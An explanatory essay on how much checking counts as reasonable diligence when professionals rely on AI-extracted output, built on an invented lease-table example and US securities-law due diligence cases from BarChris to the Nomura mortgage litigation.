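# What counts as reasonable diligence when relying on an AI system's output

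## Relying on an AI system and the legal idea of reasonable care

Reasonable diligence when using an AI system is the amount of checking that a careful person would do before acting on its output. The issue arises whenever someone signs a document, files it in court, certifies it or treats a patient based on AI output that nobody has fully confirmed. According to the National Law Review's *From Enhancement to Dependency* (2025), courts may soon have to decide how much checking counts as reasonable professional diligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, concluded in a legal statement of July 2026 that English judges can extend existing rules to AI case by case. The statement, which the law firm A&O Shearman summarises in *AI liability*, does not bind any court.

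### The lease example

Suppose a team is preparing a bond offering in which investors' money will depend on the rents from 10,000 leases. The team has an AI system extract each lease's rent, end date, and renewal and termination rights into a table, which the team will use to describe the leases in the offering document. Checking one lease by hand costs $20 and finds 80% of errors. Each missed error costs $5,000.

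The figures are invented. They leave out the error rate (the share of the system's outputs that are wrong) because a team in this position seldom knows it. Without that rate, the team cannot tell whether spending $200,000 to check every lease would be prudent or wasteful.

Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026) describe LEXI in *From Data Room to Report*. They developed it with a German law firm to review the documents of companies up for sale. LEXI answers a preset list of questions about each document and gives the supporting passage and page number for each answer. It labels an answer "exact" if it copied the answer from the document, "inferred" if it had to deduce or reformat it, and "not found" if the document has no answer. Lawyers then confirm, edit or reject each answer, and they remain responsible for the legal assessment. In a first test, an expert compared 41 extracted answers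 with reference answers, and all of them matched. The developers say this is too few for a robust estimate, and they are right, because 41 correct answers out of 41 are still compatible with an error rate of about 7%.

### Reliance, verification and care

A person relies on a statement when they act on it without establishing for themselves that it is right. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. The law regulates behaviour. A team member who sends the lease table to the printer has relied on it, even if they think it is probably full of mistakes.

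Independent verification means checking an output against a source that does not depend on the system that produced it, in this case the lease. Asking the system whether it is sure does not qualify. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warns in *AI and the Law* (2025) that a model's account of how it reached an output is not necessarily reliable. Reading the passage that a tool like LEXI highlights comes closer, because the wording comes from the lease itself. But the system chose the passage, and an amendment in another file may have since changed the rent. LEXI's developers still plan to add a function that matches amendments to the agreements they alter.

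Reasonable care is the care a prudent person would take in the circumstances, and falling short of it is negligence. The standard is objective, so a user who sincerely believed an AI system's output was accurate may still have been careless. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, favour objective standards for AI because software has no intentions in the human sense, and a rule that depended on intention might leave nobody liable for the harm software causes.

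Under the US rule, as the newsletter Fathom explains it, risky conduct is negligent only if the risk was unreasonable, so a few errors left in the table do not by themselves show carelessness. English courts ask whether a reasonable body of the profession would have acted as the professional did, and the answer changes as practice changes. In the United States, Cybersecurity Law & Strategy's *When AI Gets It Wrong* (2026) predicts that courts will consider how important the decision was, whether the output could be verified and how foreseeable the error was. In the lease example, the first factor is represented by the $5,000 cost of an uncaught error, and the second by a $20 check that finds 80% of errors. The third depends on the error rate, which is missing.

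The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is thin. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must prove that the defendant was careless. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*) reverses this burden for the registration statement, the document a company files when it offers securities to the public. Directors, underwriters (the banks that sell the securities to investors) and others who are sued must prove that they met the statute's tests of diligence. Under such a rule, a team that checked 2,000 leases with great care but kept no record could struggle to prove that it was diligent.

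### Wrong, careless, liable

Whether an AI system's output was wrong, whether the user was careless, and whether the user is liable are separate questions, though people tend to confuse them when the system makes a mistake. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

It can be hard to settle even whether an AI system's output is wrong. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reproduces a lease whose term is "five years, from January 1, 2009 to December 31, 2014", which is six years. A registration certificate in the same file gives the end date as December 31, 2013. A system could return either date and have copied it accurately from the file.

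An output can be plainly wrong even when the user was not careless. The Law Commission imagines a diagnostic system with a bias in its training data that the developer's tests did not reveal and the doctor could not have known about. The patient is harmed even though everyone involved may have acted reasonably. The lease team could face a milder version of this problem, because even if it paid for a check of all 10,000 leases, the check would miss one error in five.

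A team can also be careless without being liable. To win in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable loss. If the team skipped a check it ought to have made, but the check would have missed the error anyway, the team can argue that skipping it did not cause the loss.

A user can also be liable without having been careless. A non-delegable duty stays with its holder even when someone or something else does the work. *AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the taskforce added this point to its final statement, giving as examples employers' duty to provide a safe system of work and hospitals' duty to treat patients safely. A&O Shearman explain that a hospital trust could therefore have to pay for harm caused by a fault in another company's diagnostic tool, even after taking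 every reasonable step. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Section 11 treats the company that issues the securities about as strictly, since the diligence defences are open to everyone except the issuer.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects from liability anyone who has taken specified steps. If a regulator announced that reading 500 leases chosen at random was enough, a team that did so would not be liable for any errors that turned up in the other 9,500. The advantage is that the team knows beforehand what it has to do, whereas under a standard of reasonable care it learns this for certain only when a court rules, perhaps years later.

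### Errors of commission and omission

An error of commission is visible in the output. If the system's table lists the annual rent as $120,000 but the lease sets it at $102,000, someone who compares the two will see the difference. The comparison takes little time when the system has supplied the page number.

An error of omission occurs when the output leaves out something it should include. For example, the lease might let the tenant leave after three years if a neighbouring shop closes, but the table does not mention it. No entry in the table would lead a reviewer to that clause. Williams makes the strong claim that reviewing the output cannot catch such an error even in principle, because "the only way to find it is to redo the work". For the lease team, this means rereading the whole lease.

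A "not found" label helps a little because it gives a reviewer an explicit claim to check, although checking it still requires reading the whole document. The label doesn't cover terms that were never on the list of questions, and a standard list is most likely to omit unusual clauses. Some tools have a related weakness in their training. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026) warns that platforms trained on ordinary commercial contracts will fail to detect subtle risks in specialised provisions.

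Researchers measure roughly the same distinction with two figures. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the terms in the document that the system found. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose models on 24 public contracts in which lawyers had marked 508 terms. Precision ranged from 69% to 78% and recall from 86% to 90%, so the models missed at least a tenth of the marked terms. These figures are poor guides to the true error rate. The scoring required identical wording for some fields, so a harmless difference could count as a mistake, and the researchers work for a company whose own model came first in the comparison. Still, the study shows why one accuracy figure is not enough, since GPT-5.4 had the best recall of the five but the worst precision.

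The same caution applies to the 80% in the lease example, which combines both kinds of error. A reviewer who only compared each entry with its highlighted passage might catch nearly every incorrect rent but hardly any missing clauses. Investors can lose money from either kind of error, and Section 11 covers both untrue statements and omissions.

### Instrument, subordinate or expert

To work out how much a user must check an AI system's output, lawyers often start by comparing the system to something courts have dealt with before.

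An AI system could be seen as an instrument, like a surveyor's laser rangefinder. The surveyor chooses a suitable device, tests it, stays within its limits and rechecks absurd readings, but does not remeasure every wall with a tape. Powell notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the US law on acting through other people, regards computer programs as "mere instrumentalities" of the person using them. The UK taskforce likewise describes AI in a professional's hands as a tool. On this view, the lease team owes most of its care at the start, when it chooses the system and tries it on leases whose terms the team already knows. The team must still oversee the outputs, because the taskforce also thinks that failing to do so is likely to be negligent. AI models also hold their accuracy less well than rangefinders. They change continually, as Williams points out, and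 their performance can shift even within one named version.

An AI system could also be treated as a subordinate. A partner who hands the leases to a trainee has to give clear instructions and review the work, closely at first and less closely once the trainee has proved reliable. An employer is also generally liable for an employee's careless mistakes at work, even when the supervision was faultless. This is called vicarious liability. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2024), courts will probably identify an AI agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, by looking at who supervised it, monitored it and could direct it. The UK taskforce rejects vicarious liability for AI systems because it applies only when another legal person is itself liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) object to the comparison on practical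 grounds. Incentives and penalties influence how human agents behave, but AI agents are software, so they would instead use the law of agency as a list of harms for engineers to design against.

Users have the least checking to do if an AI system is treated as an expert. A company director may generally accept an auditor's report without redoing the audit unless there is a red flag, a fact that should shake confidence in the source and so requires further inquiry. If the AI system counted as an expert, the lease team could print the table as long as nothing in it looked wrong. Section 11 has a similar, lighter test for experts' statements, but its experts are accountants, engineers, appraisers and others "whose profession gives authority to a statement", and they must have consented to the use of their names. Investors can then sue them over what they certified.

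An AI system holds no licence that a professional body could withdraw, cannot give legal consent to be named, and has no liability of its own. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *Agentic AI Part II* that AI agents cannot pay damages or appear in court. The vendor can do both, but many vendors' contracts disclaim accuracy and limit liability, which leaves the risk with the user. A human expert who signs has something to lose by being wrong, and others are allowed to rely on the signature partly because they can recover damages from the expert if it turns out to be worthless.

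The right legal comparison may depend more on the task than on the system. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes applying product-liability rules when a person uses AI purely as a tool, and the rules for contractors and professional advisers when a person and an AI plan something together. For a system that strays from its assignment, the paper proposes the rules for employees who do the same. Using a system to extract rent figures from leases looks like tool use, while asking it which tenants are likely to default is closer to taking advice.

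### Vouching for output to other people

Underwriters, lawyers, doctors and company directors use AI output in work that other people depend on. They vouch for that work by signing it or simply by giving the advice or treatment. The buyers of the bonds will never see the leases, and they are the first to lose money if the table is wrong. Williams explains that a lawyer who certifies a court filing is taking personal responsibility for it, whatever the tool produced, and not certifying that it was appropriate to rely on the tool.

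Someone who relies on AI output for their own purposes is in a different position. An investor who bought all the leased buildings with its own money could skip every check and would mainly be risking that money. Such carelessness matters in law mainly when the person tries to recover the loss from someone else. The taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. A court would probably reduce the driver's damages for contributory negligence, the share of the fault that lies with the injured person. Lawfare compares a doctor who uses a tool knowing its error rate with a person who replaces their lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. It argues that the developer is not solely to blame in either case. The cases differ in who bears the risk, which falls on the patient in the first and on the user in the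 second.

Some people who vouch for an AI system's output can check it much more easily than others. The Law Commission regards lawyers' citations as a simple case, because a lawyer can look up whether a judgment exists and what it says. Its hard case is a system that diagnoses a tumour and recommends chemotherapy. There may be evidence that such systems outperform doctors at the analysis, and a doctor who overrules the system might be in breach of duty. The lease team is in between. It has the original of every document in the table, but there are 10,000 of them and the team's own check misses one error in five.

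## Investigating a statement or relying on an expert: the two tests in securities law

If the lease table goes into a registration statement for bonds sold to the American public, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 governs how much the people behind the offering must check. To protect themselves from liability, they have to investigate most of the document. They can accept an expert's part without investigating, unless they have reason to doubt it. Whether they have to investigate the lease table depends on which of these rules applies to a table made by software.

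### Who can be sued, and what they must prove

An investor can sue if the registration statement, when it took legal effect, contained an untrue statement or left out something needed to keep it from misleading. The error must be material, which roughly means important enough to affect a sensible investor's decision. The investor doesn't have to show that anyone lied, and usually doesn't have to show that he or she read the document. The U.S. Code lists the possible defendants: everyone who signed the statement, every director, anyone who agreed to be named in it as a future director, every underwriter, and experts for the parts they prepared or certified. An investor can collect the whole loss from any one of them, with some limits for outside directors and underwriters. A defendant can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the loss.

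Section 11 does not state why the issuer alone has no diligence defence, but one reason is obvious. The issuer holds the records, prepares the document and receives the investors' money, so if it had the defence, a careful issuer could keep money it had raised on a false statement. Checking therefore helps the issuer of the lease bonds only by removing errors. If the issuer had people reread all 10,000 leases and they still missed a material termination right, the rereading would be no defence.

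All the other defendants can escape by proving their own diligence. When the evidence is unclear, they lose.

### The two tests

The due diligence defence applies to every part of the statement that does not rest on an expert's authority. A defendant must prove that they investigated reasonably, that the investigation gave them good reason to believe the part was true and left out nothing material, and that they did believe this.

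The reliance defence applies to the expertised portion, the part made on the authority of a named expert. For this part, a defendant must prove only that they did not believe it was untrue or incomplete and had no reasonable ground to believe so. A director who never thought about the audited accounts can meet this test, as long as nothing came up that should have worried them. The expert, however, must have investigated their own statement. The lighter test also covers copies of, and extracts from, public official documents.

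Section 11(c) defines reasonableness for both defences by the standard of "a prudent man in the management of his own property". The underwriters of the lease bonds must therefore check the table as carefully as a prudent person would before investing their own money in the buildings, even though most of the money at risk belongs to the bond buyers.

### Knowledge, trust and verification in BarChris

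In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp*, McLean (1968), a federal judge in New York, had to work out what these words require and found no earlier decision directly on the point. BarChris built bowling alleys. It sold bonds to the public in May 1961 and filed for bankruptcy in October 1962, after the industry had built more alleys than it could fill. The prospectus, the part of the registration statement meant for investors, put unfilled orders at $6,905,000 when the correct figure was $2,415,000. It omitted $386,615 that the company owed its officers and did not disclose that many customers had fallen behind on their payments.

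McLean found some of the errors immaterial. The prospectus overstated sales for 1960 by $653,900, or nearly 8%, but he thought an average prudent investor would not have cared, because sales had more than doubled in a year on either figure. He did find balance-sheet errors material, because they raised the ratio of current assets to current liabilities from about 1.6 to 1.9, which made the company look better able to pay its debts. By the same reasoning, one mistyped rent among 10,000 leases would probably be immaterial, but an AI system's failure to catch the same kind of termination clause in hundreds of leases could well be material. A reviewer should therefore care more about repeated errors than isolated ones.

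Kircher, the treasurer, was an accountant who knew the company's finances thoroughly. He argued that he had never worked on a registration statement before, that he had relied on the lawyers and auditors, and that they could have found the facts in the company's books. His defense failed for every part of the document. McLean held that he could not rely even on the auditors for the audited 1960 figures, because he knew enough to have reason to think they were partly wrong. A property manager who knows that a large tenant has moved out would be in the same position if the lease table, or an appraiser's report, still counted the rent.

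Birnbaum was a young in-house lawyer who had become a director a month before the offering. He had no personal knowledge of the accounts, so he could rely on the auditing firm, Peat, Marwick, for the 1960 figures. He relied on Kircher and the lawyers for everything else, which was not enough because they were colleagues and advisers rather than experts whose authority backed the text. The court treated two outside directors the same way. One of them, a banker named Auslander, never saw the final document and wrongly assumed that the auditors were responsible for all its figures.

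Grant, the company's outside lawyer and a director, drafted the document. McLean accepted that Grant was honest and that the officers had misled him. Grant argued that a finding against him would oblige company lawyers to audit their clients. McLean agreed that an audit would be too much to ask, but thought it reasonable to require "a check of matters easily verifiable". Grant had never asked to see the contracts behind the figure for unfilled orders. He had not read the financing agreements either, so he did not know that they exposed the company to 100% of certain liabilities rather than 25%.

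The underwriters, eight investment banks led by Drexel, asked good questions. Their lawyer, Ballard, insisted that the figure for unfilled orders be "hard and fast", and asked whether BarChris might have to take alleys back from customers who could not pay. Kircher gave reassuring answers. Ballard then sent a junior lawyer to the company for a day. The junior lawyer asked for the major contracts, was told there was no file of them, and later remembered seeing only an insurance policy. Nobody had written up the minutes of several executive committee meetings, which Kircher described as routine. His notes of those meetings recorded a long discussion of customers' unpaid debts and showed that the company was building, or about to build, twelve alleys for which it had no contracts.

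McLean held that the underwriters had to make some reasonable attempt to verify management's answers, not just ask questions. If they could take management's word, making them liable would give investors no extra protection. The underwriters pointed to New York corporate law, which lets directors rely to some extent on a company's officers. McLean replied that directors put officers in a position of trust, whereas underwriters do not choose them and deal with them partly as adversaries. Drexel, which had delegated the examination of the records to its lawyers, had to bear the consequences of their failure, as did the other seven banks, which had done nothing themselves.

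### An investigation that passed

Three years later a group of underwriters passed the same test. Leasco, a data-processing company, offered its own securities in exchange for shares of Reliance, an insurer. Quimbee's *Feit v. Leasco Data Processing Equipment Corporation* explains that Leasco mainly wanted Reliance's "surplus surplus", about $100 million in cash and similar assets that regulations did not require the insurer to keep. The offering documents did not state the amount.

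*In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Cote, 2004), a later decision of the New York court, recounts what Leasco's underwriters did. They examined all the available financial data, including the audit, studied the company's minutes, records and major agreements, and questioned its main bank. They also went through the draft registration statement line by line and read the correspondence on the omitted subject. Jack Weinstein, the judge in the Leasco case, expected underwriters to "play devil's advocate" and found that all this had "just barely" satisfied the standard.

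The omission was still in the document, so Section 11 evidently does not require that an investigation succeed. Cote also states that a defendant who made no reasonable investigation loses even if a reasonable one would have found nothing. This is harsher than ordinary negligence, under which the lease team could argue that a skipped check would have missed the error anyway. The team can be excused for the one error in five that its check misses, but only if it carried out a reasonable check.

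### Whose statements count as an expert's

Some of the BarChris defendants argued that they had no duty to investigate because lawyers, whom they counted as experts, had prepared the whole registration statement. Judge McLean called this an unreasonable construction of the statute. Lawyers draft almost every registration statement, so if their drafting turned the contents into expert statements, directors and underwriters would hardly ever have to investigate anything.

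He read the auditors' part just as narrowly. Peat, Marwick had certified only the balance sheet at the end of 1960 and the earnings statements for the five years up to then. The figures for early 1961 were unaudited. A footnote to the audited balance sheet referred readers to a passage describing the company's methods, but that did not make the passage the auditors' statement.

The collapse of the telephone company WorldCom tested these limits on a much larger scale. Weil, Gotshal & Manges' *Worldcom And Beyond* puts the company's two bond offerings at about $5 billion in May 2000 and $11.9 billion in May 2001. In the first quarter of 2001, senior managers hid $771 million of the cost of carrying calls by booking it as an asset. Restated accounts later changed net equity from about $50 billion to roughly minus $20 billion. The underwriters argued that they could rely on WorldCom's auditor,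 Arthur Andersen, for the annual accounts it had audited and the quarterly figures it had only reviewed. They asked Cote to rule in their favour without a trial.

Cote set three conditions for an accountant's opinion to count as an expert's under Section 11. It must be an audit opinion, the registration statement must report it, and the accountant must consent to its inclusion. Andersen's opinions on the annual accounts could qualify. For the quarterly figures, the underwriters had comfort letters, in which an auditor describes its review of unaudited figures. These letters do not meet the conditions because a review is not an audit. In a review, the accountant does not test the records, evaluate internal controls or look for outside evidence that management's answers are true.

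The rule on comfort letters reflects a deliberate trade-off by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. In 1979, to encourage auditors to review quarterly figures, the SEC promised that these reviews would not expose them to liability under Section 11, but it also made clear that underwriters and directors could not treat the reviews as expert statements. eCFR's *Consents required in special cases*, the text of the SEC's Rule 436 as of June 2026, keeps this exclusion. Someone who wants to rely on an accountant without investigating therefore needs one who has done the full work and accepts liability for it.

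Cote called a comfort letter important evidence of a reasonable investigation, though not sufficient by itself. The underwriters warned that they would then have to hire their own accountants to repeat the auditor's work. She replied that there are many kinds of inquiry between collecting a letter and auditing the company again.

### Red flags

Defendants lose the right to rely even on audited accounts when there is a red flag, which Cote defines as any information that would strip a defendant of confidence in the accuracy of the expert's part. It need not be evidence of fraud or of a bad audit. The underwriters argued that only "clear and direct notice" of an accounting problem should count. Cote rejected this because the statutory test is what a prudent person would have had reason to believe.

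The disputed warning sign in WorldCom was the share of revenue that the company spent on carrying calls. It reported 39.6% for 2000, which the investors calculated was well below the figures for its closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint. The underwriters argued that anyone could have made the comparison and that nobody had announced that it pointed to fraud. Cote answered that they still had to apply their own expertise to public information, and left it to a jury to decide whether a prudent underwriter would have inquired. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had also borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares and badly needed the price to stay up. Cote did not consider this a red flag that obliged the underwriters to inquire, because it gave him a motive to manipulate the accounts but did not show that he was untrustworthy.

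In the lease example, the equivalent of the ratio would be a table implying rents far above those of similar buildings nearby. That would give a prudent reader a reason to open some leases, even if a qualified appraiser had signed the table. On Cote's reasoning, the landlord's need for high rents to repay a loan would not be reason enough.

A red flag does not prove a statement wrong, and someone who finds one can regain the right to rely on the statement by investigating. *In re Software Toolworks Inc. Securities Litigation* (Hall, 1994), decided by the federal appeals court for the western states, is an example. While preparing a share offering for Toolworks, which sold computer games, the underwriters found a memorandum from Hyosung, a Korean manufacturer. According to the memorandum, Hyosung had backdated a contract so that Toolworks could count $1.7 million of revenue in an earlier financial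 year. Toolworks' auditor, Deloitte, had approved the accounting.

When the underwriters asked Deloitte to explain, it told them that the two companies had made the agreement in March but had not put it in writing until April. The underwriters then insisted that Deloitte reconfirm this contract and similar ones in writing, and asked other accounting firms whether the method was sound. The court held that they could keep relying on the audit. Hall added that the investors might have been right if the underwriters had done nothing more after finding the memorandum.

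The underwriters' defence was weaker for events shortly before the offering. The financial magazine Barron's had criticised Toolworks' accounting, and the SEC had begun reviewing the prospectus. Toolworks then made the quarter look prosperous by booking large consignment sales, in which the buyer can return unsold goods. Cote puts these sales at $7 million and says the company later reversed them. By her account, the underwriters had done little more than accept the company's assurances that the sales were legitimate, so the appeals court sent this part of the case to trial.

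On Hyosung, the underwriters had consulted outside accountants as well as Deloitte. They had also telephoned Walmart when a memorandum from the retailer appeared to give it a right to return undamaged games, and Walmart told them the memorandum was mistaken. But for the consignment sales, they had mostly the word of the company whose figures were in doubt. A reviewer who notices a strange rent in an AI-made table and asks the same system whether it is correct is likewise relying on the source of the doubtful figure. It would be better to open the lease or call the tenant.

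### Rule 176 and the speed of modern offerings

McLean declined to lay down a fixed amount of verification for every case, and the SEC has not done so either. In Rule 176, the Securities and Exchange Commission (2014) instead lists eight circumstances that bear on whether an investigation, or a ground for belief, was reasonable:

- the type of issuer
- the type of security
- the type of person whose conduct is in question
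- for an officer, the office held
- for a director, whether they have another relationship with the issuer
- whether the person reasonably relied on officers, employees or others whose jobs should have made them aware of the facts
- for an underwriter, the type of underwriting arrangement, the underwriter's role and the information available about the company
- for facts or documents incorporated from earlier filings, whether the person was responsible for them when they were filed

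The rule grew out of complaints about how quickly companies could sell securities. In the early 1980s the SEC began letting large, widely followed companies register securities in advance, sell them in batches over the next two years, and refer to reports already on file instead of repeating them. A company could now pick an underwriter and sell its bonds within hours, whereas underwriters had previously had weeks to investigate. Banks feared that a careful underwriter would lose business to a rival willing to investigate less.

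Many lawyers think the law should have changed in response. Cote quotes the law professor John Coffee, who reported a widespread view that serious investigation is not feasible in these offerings. Another professor, Donald Langevoort, saw a strong practical case for freeing underwriters from any duty to inquire "short of recklessness". In 2001 a committee of the American Bar Association told the SEC that underwriters could not meet the standard in the market at that time.

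According to Cote, the SEC replied that underwriters should do the work before the rush. They can study likely clients' filings as they appear, attend meetings after each quarter's results and help draft the regular reports. Different methods are acceptable if they are "equally thorough". The SEC refused to accept competitive pressure as an excuse and pointed out that no underwriter is compelled to go ahead before finishing its investigation. It also rejected requests to turn Rule 176 into a safe harbour.

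This deals with the shortage of time better than with the cost, because a bank could follow a company for years and then lose the offering to a competitor. The SEC's partial answer was the practice of appointing one law firm in advance to investigate for whichever banks the company eventually chooses. Still, the critics were mostly arguing for a different law, and Cote held that the prudent-person standard had not been diluted. The lease team would find it especially hard to plead lack of time, because its 10,000 leases existed long before the offering and someone could have checked the extracted terms as each lease came in.

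### Can AI output be an expert's statement?

The usual objection to treating the lease table as expertised is that nobody consents to be named and sued for what an AI system produces. As PwC notes, the Securities Act requires a company to file the written consent of any expert it names as having prepared or certified part of its registration statement. Rule 436 likewise refers to the consent of "persons", which software cannot give.

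The purpose of the law supports the objection. If underwriters could rely on software as they rely on an auditor, investors might be able to sue only the issuer, which could be bankrupt, as BarChris and WorldCom both were soon after their offerings.

But the consent requirement is weaker than it looks. The reliance defence refers to the authority of an expert but doesn't mention consent, which appears in the provision that makes experts liable. Cote still treats consent as a condition of the defence. The SEC can also waive it. CustomsMobile's *Application to dispense with consent* reproduces a rule that lets a company ask to proceed without an expert's consent if getting it would be impracticable or cause undue hardship. The SEC went further for companies audited by Arthur Andersen, WorldCom's auditor, which collapsed in 2002. A special rule in eCFR's *Written consents* relieved these companies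 of the usual need for Andersen's consent.

These exceptions help when a signature is missing, but Andersen was still a firm of accountants that had carried out audits. The problem with an AI system is more basic, because however accurate it is, it does not belong to a profession that could give its statements authority.

McLean's reasoning about the lawyers in BarChris may be the strongest argument against treating AI output as expertised. The lawyers were licensed professionals, and a court could have held them liable for bad work, yet their drafting did not relieve anyone of the duty to investigate. One reason was that they had drafted the whole registration statement, which an AI system could also do. If AI output were automatically expertised, a company could spare its directors and underwriters nearly all investigation by having software write the statement.

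Figures from an AI system can sometimes be expertised. Suppose an appraiser uses the system to read the leases, signs a valuation based on the results and consents to being named. The valuation is then an expert's statement, and other people can rely on it. The appraiser, however, has to prove that they reasonably investigated their own statement, so they become responsible for checking the AI output. If the underwriters know that the appraiser copied the table without opening a lease, that is a red flag.

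A software vendor could try to fill the same role by certifying the table and accepting liability, but it would still have to persuade a court that its profession gave authority to the statement. A vendor that supplies a reassuring accuracy report but disclaims liability in its contract offers something closer to a comfort letter.

Most companies would probably present the table as their own work. SEC staff guidance, reprinted by PwC, covers a similar case, in which management uses an outside expert's report to value the assets of a business it has bought. If the company attributes the figures to itself, it does not need the expert's consent, but the figures then do not rest on an expert's authority, so directors and underwriters have to investigate them. The same should hold for a table that management says it prepared with AI.

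The lighter test covers extracts from public official documents, so underwriters might not have to investigate a list of building owners that the company presents as an extract from a public land register, even if an AI system compiled it. They would lose the defence if they had reason to think that the list was not a fair extract. Leases are private contracts, so this rule does not cover the rents.

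### AI as a means of investigation

AI output that cannot replace an investigation may still be part of one. Section 11 does not prescribe a method, and Cote's "many modes of inquiry" leave room for software. Suppose that the landlord's staff typed the lease table by hand. The underwriters have an AI system read all 10,000 leases and list every entry that differs from the table, and people then open the leases in question. This compares management's figures with the contracts behind them, which is exactly what BarChris's underwriters failed to do for the unfilled orders. It also covers every lease, while a purely human check might have to settle for a sample. (How well a sample can support an investigation was part of the dispute in FHFA v. Nomura, a case about mortgage bonds.)

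The comparison is worth much less if the same AI system made the table, since it may repeat its own mistakes. A similar problem arose in BarChris. Berardi, the accountant who did most of the 1960 audit, made a list of alleys from the company's contract file and compared it with a list made by Kircher. The lists agreed, which satisfied him, but both came from the company's information and both were misleading. They included an alley called Heavenly Lanes, which Berardi counted as sold. He never realised that it was the same alley as Capitol Lanes, which BarChris still owned and operated.

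Underwriters who use AI to investigate would also remain responsible for the quality of the investigation, just as Drexel was for its lawyers' work. Giving the system a folder of documents is not enough if important ones are missing. In BarChris, the most revealing records were Kircher's notes for minutes that nobody had written up. A program that read every page in the minute books would not have found them. Someone had to notice that minutes were missing and refuse to accept that the meetings were routine.

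AI could make the standard stricter over time. McLean distinguished an audit, which was too much to ask of Grant, from matters that he could easily have verified. Reading thousands of contracts used to be too much to ask as well. If software can now compare them all with the prospectus at little cost, an underwriter will find it harder to argue that this check would have been unreasonable. Rule 176 already includes the availability of information among its factors.

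Underwriters have no general duty to investigate audited accounts, which are part of the expertised portion. Some might therefore prefer not to have an AI system search the accounts for oddities, since it can only turn up red flags that they must then resolve. WorldCom limits the benefit of not looking, because the underwriters in that case had to answer for a discrepancy in public figures that a prudent reader might have questioned, whether or not they had noticed it.

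## Checking a sample of automated results: the Nomura mortgage case

From 2005 to 2007, the investment bank Nomura used software to help screen tens of thousands of home loans and sold securities backed by 15,806 of them. To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank puts many home loans into a trust and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The investors cannot inspect the loan files, so they depend on the bank's description of the loans.

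Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress chartered to support the mortgage market, paid about $2 billion for their share of seven of these securities. After the housing market collapsed, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which had taken control of both companies, brought sixteen lawsuits against banks. Fifteen settled, for more than $20 billion in total. The other, against Nomura and RBS, went to trial. RBS had underwritten four of the seven securities. Before the trial, Cote (2014), who was also the judge in WorldCom, ruled in *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc* that no reasonable jury could find that either bank had investigated properly.

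Nomura's position was much like the lease team's. Each loan had a file, and the lenders that had made the loans summarised the files in a spreadsheet called the loan tape. Nomura had to decide how many files people should open before it repeated the lenders' figures to investors.

### How software screened the valuations

One of those figures was the loan-to-value ratio, which compares the loan with the appraised value of the home. A $160,000 loan on a $200,000 house has a ratio of 80%. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc.* (2017), noted that loans with ratios of 95% to 100% were 4.5 times more likely to default than loans at 80%. An inflated appraisal lowers the ratio and makes a risky loan look safe. The appraisals came from the lenders, who wanted to sell the loans.

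Nomura sent the tape to one of two outside firms. Hansen ran most of its loans through an automated valuation model, a program that estimates what a home is worth from a database of property sales. CoreLogic started with a cheaper program, which scored each loan from 0 to 25 for its risk of fraud or default. The review then went as follows:

1. If a loan scored 0, the review ended.
2. If it scored 1 to 9, an automated valuation model was supposed to estimate the home's value. The review ended if the estimate was within 10% of the lender's appraisal for a subprime loan (one to a borrower with poor credit) or within 15% for an Alt-A loan (a grade between subprime and prime).
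3. If the estimate was outside that threshold, or the loan scored 10 or more, Nomura usually ordered a broker's opinion. A property broker looked at the house from the street and compared it with similar homes, without knowing the lender's appraisal.
4. If the broker's final value was still outside the threshold, Nomura was supposed to reject the loan unless the lender could justify its appraisal.

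About 52% of the 15,806 loans scored zero. Nomura screened 46,032 loans, including many that it did not put into these securities, and ordered brokers' opinions for 8,003 (17.4%). The securities included 162 loans that failed the threshold even after a broker's opinion. Of these, 122 came from two lenders, and Nomura had no record of why it kept them.

Nomura told the court that more than 90% of the loans it bought had received a valuation review. After the trial, Cote (2015) found in *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc* that fewer than half of the loans in the securities had received one, because she did not count a score of zero as a review. Similarly, a team using an AI system could claim to have reviewed a whole table when people had checked only the entries the system marked as doubtful.

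A low score can be a good reason to skip a check if someone has measured how often low-scoring items turn out to be wrong. Nomura could have ordered brokers' opinions for a few hundred randomly chosen loans that had scored zero. Its staff discussed something similar in April 2006, after they rejected 90 appraisals from one lender and the lender disputed only about ten of the rejections. A trader asked whether they should test more values, even for loans that had passed the first screen. Joseph Kohout, the head of the group that reviewed loans, thought it "would not be a bad idea" but warned that Nomura might lose future deals with the lender, and they did not pursue it.

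The thresholds could also hide errors that mattered. Suppose the model valued the $200,000 house at $182,000. The difference is 9%, so a subprime loan would pass, but its loan-to-value ratio would be 88% on the model's figure rather than 80%. Some tolerance is unavoidable because neither appraisals nor models are exact. Random differences would roughly cancel out over thousands of loans, but inflated appraisals would not. When RBS had brokers look at some of the homes behind one security, eight of nine values came out below the lender's. A lease team that ignored small differences in rent would also need to check whether most of them favoured the landlord.

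### Samples that could not describe the other loans

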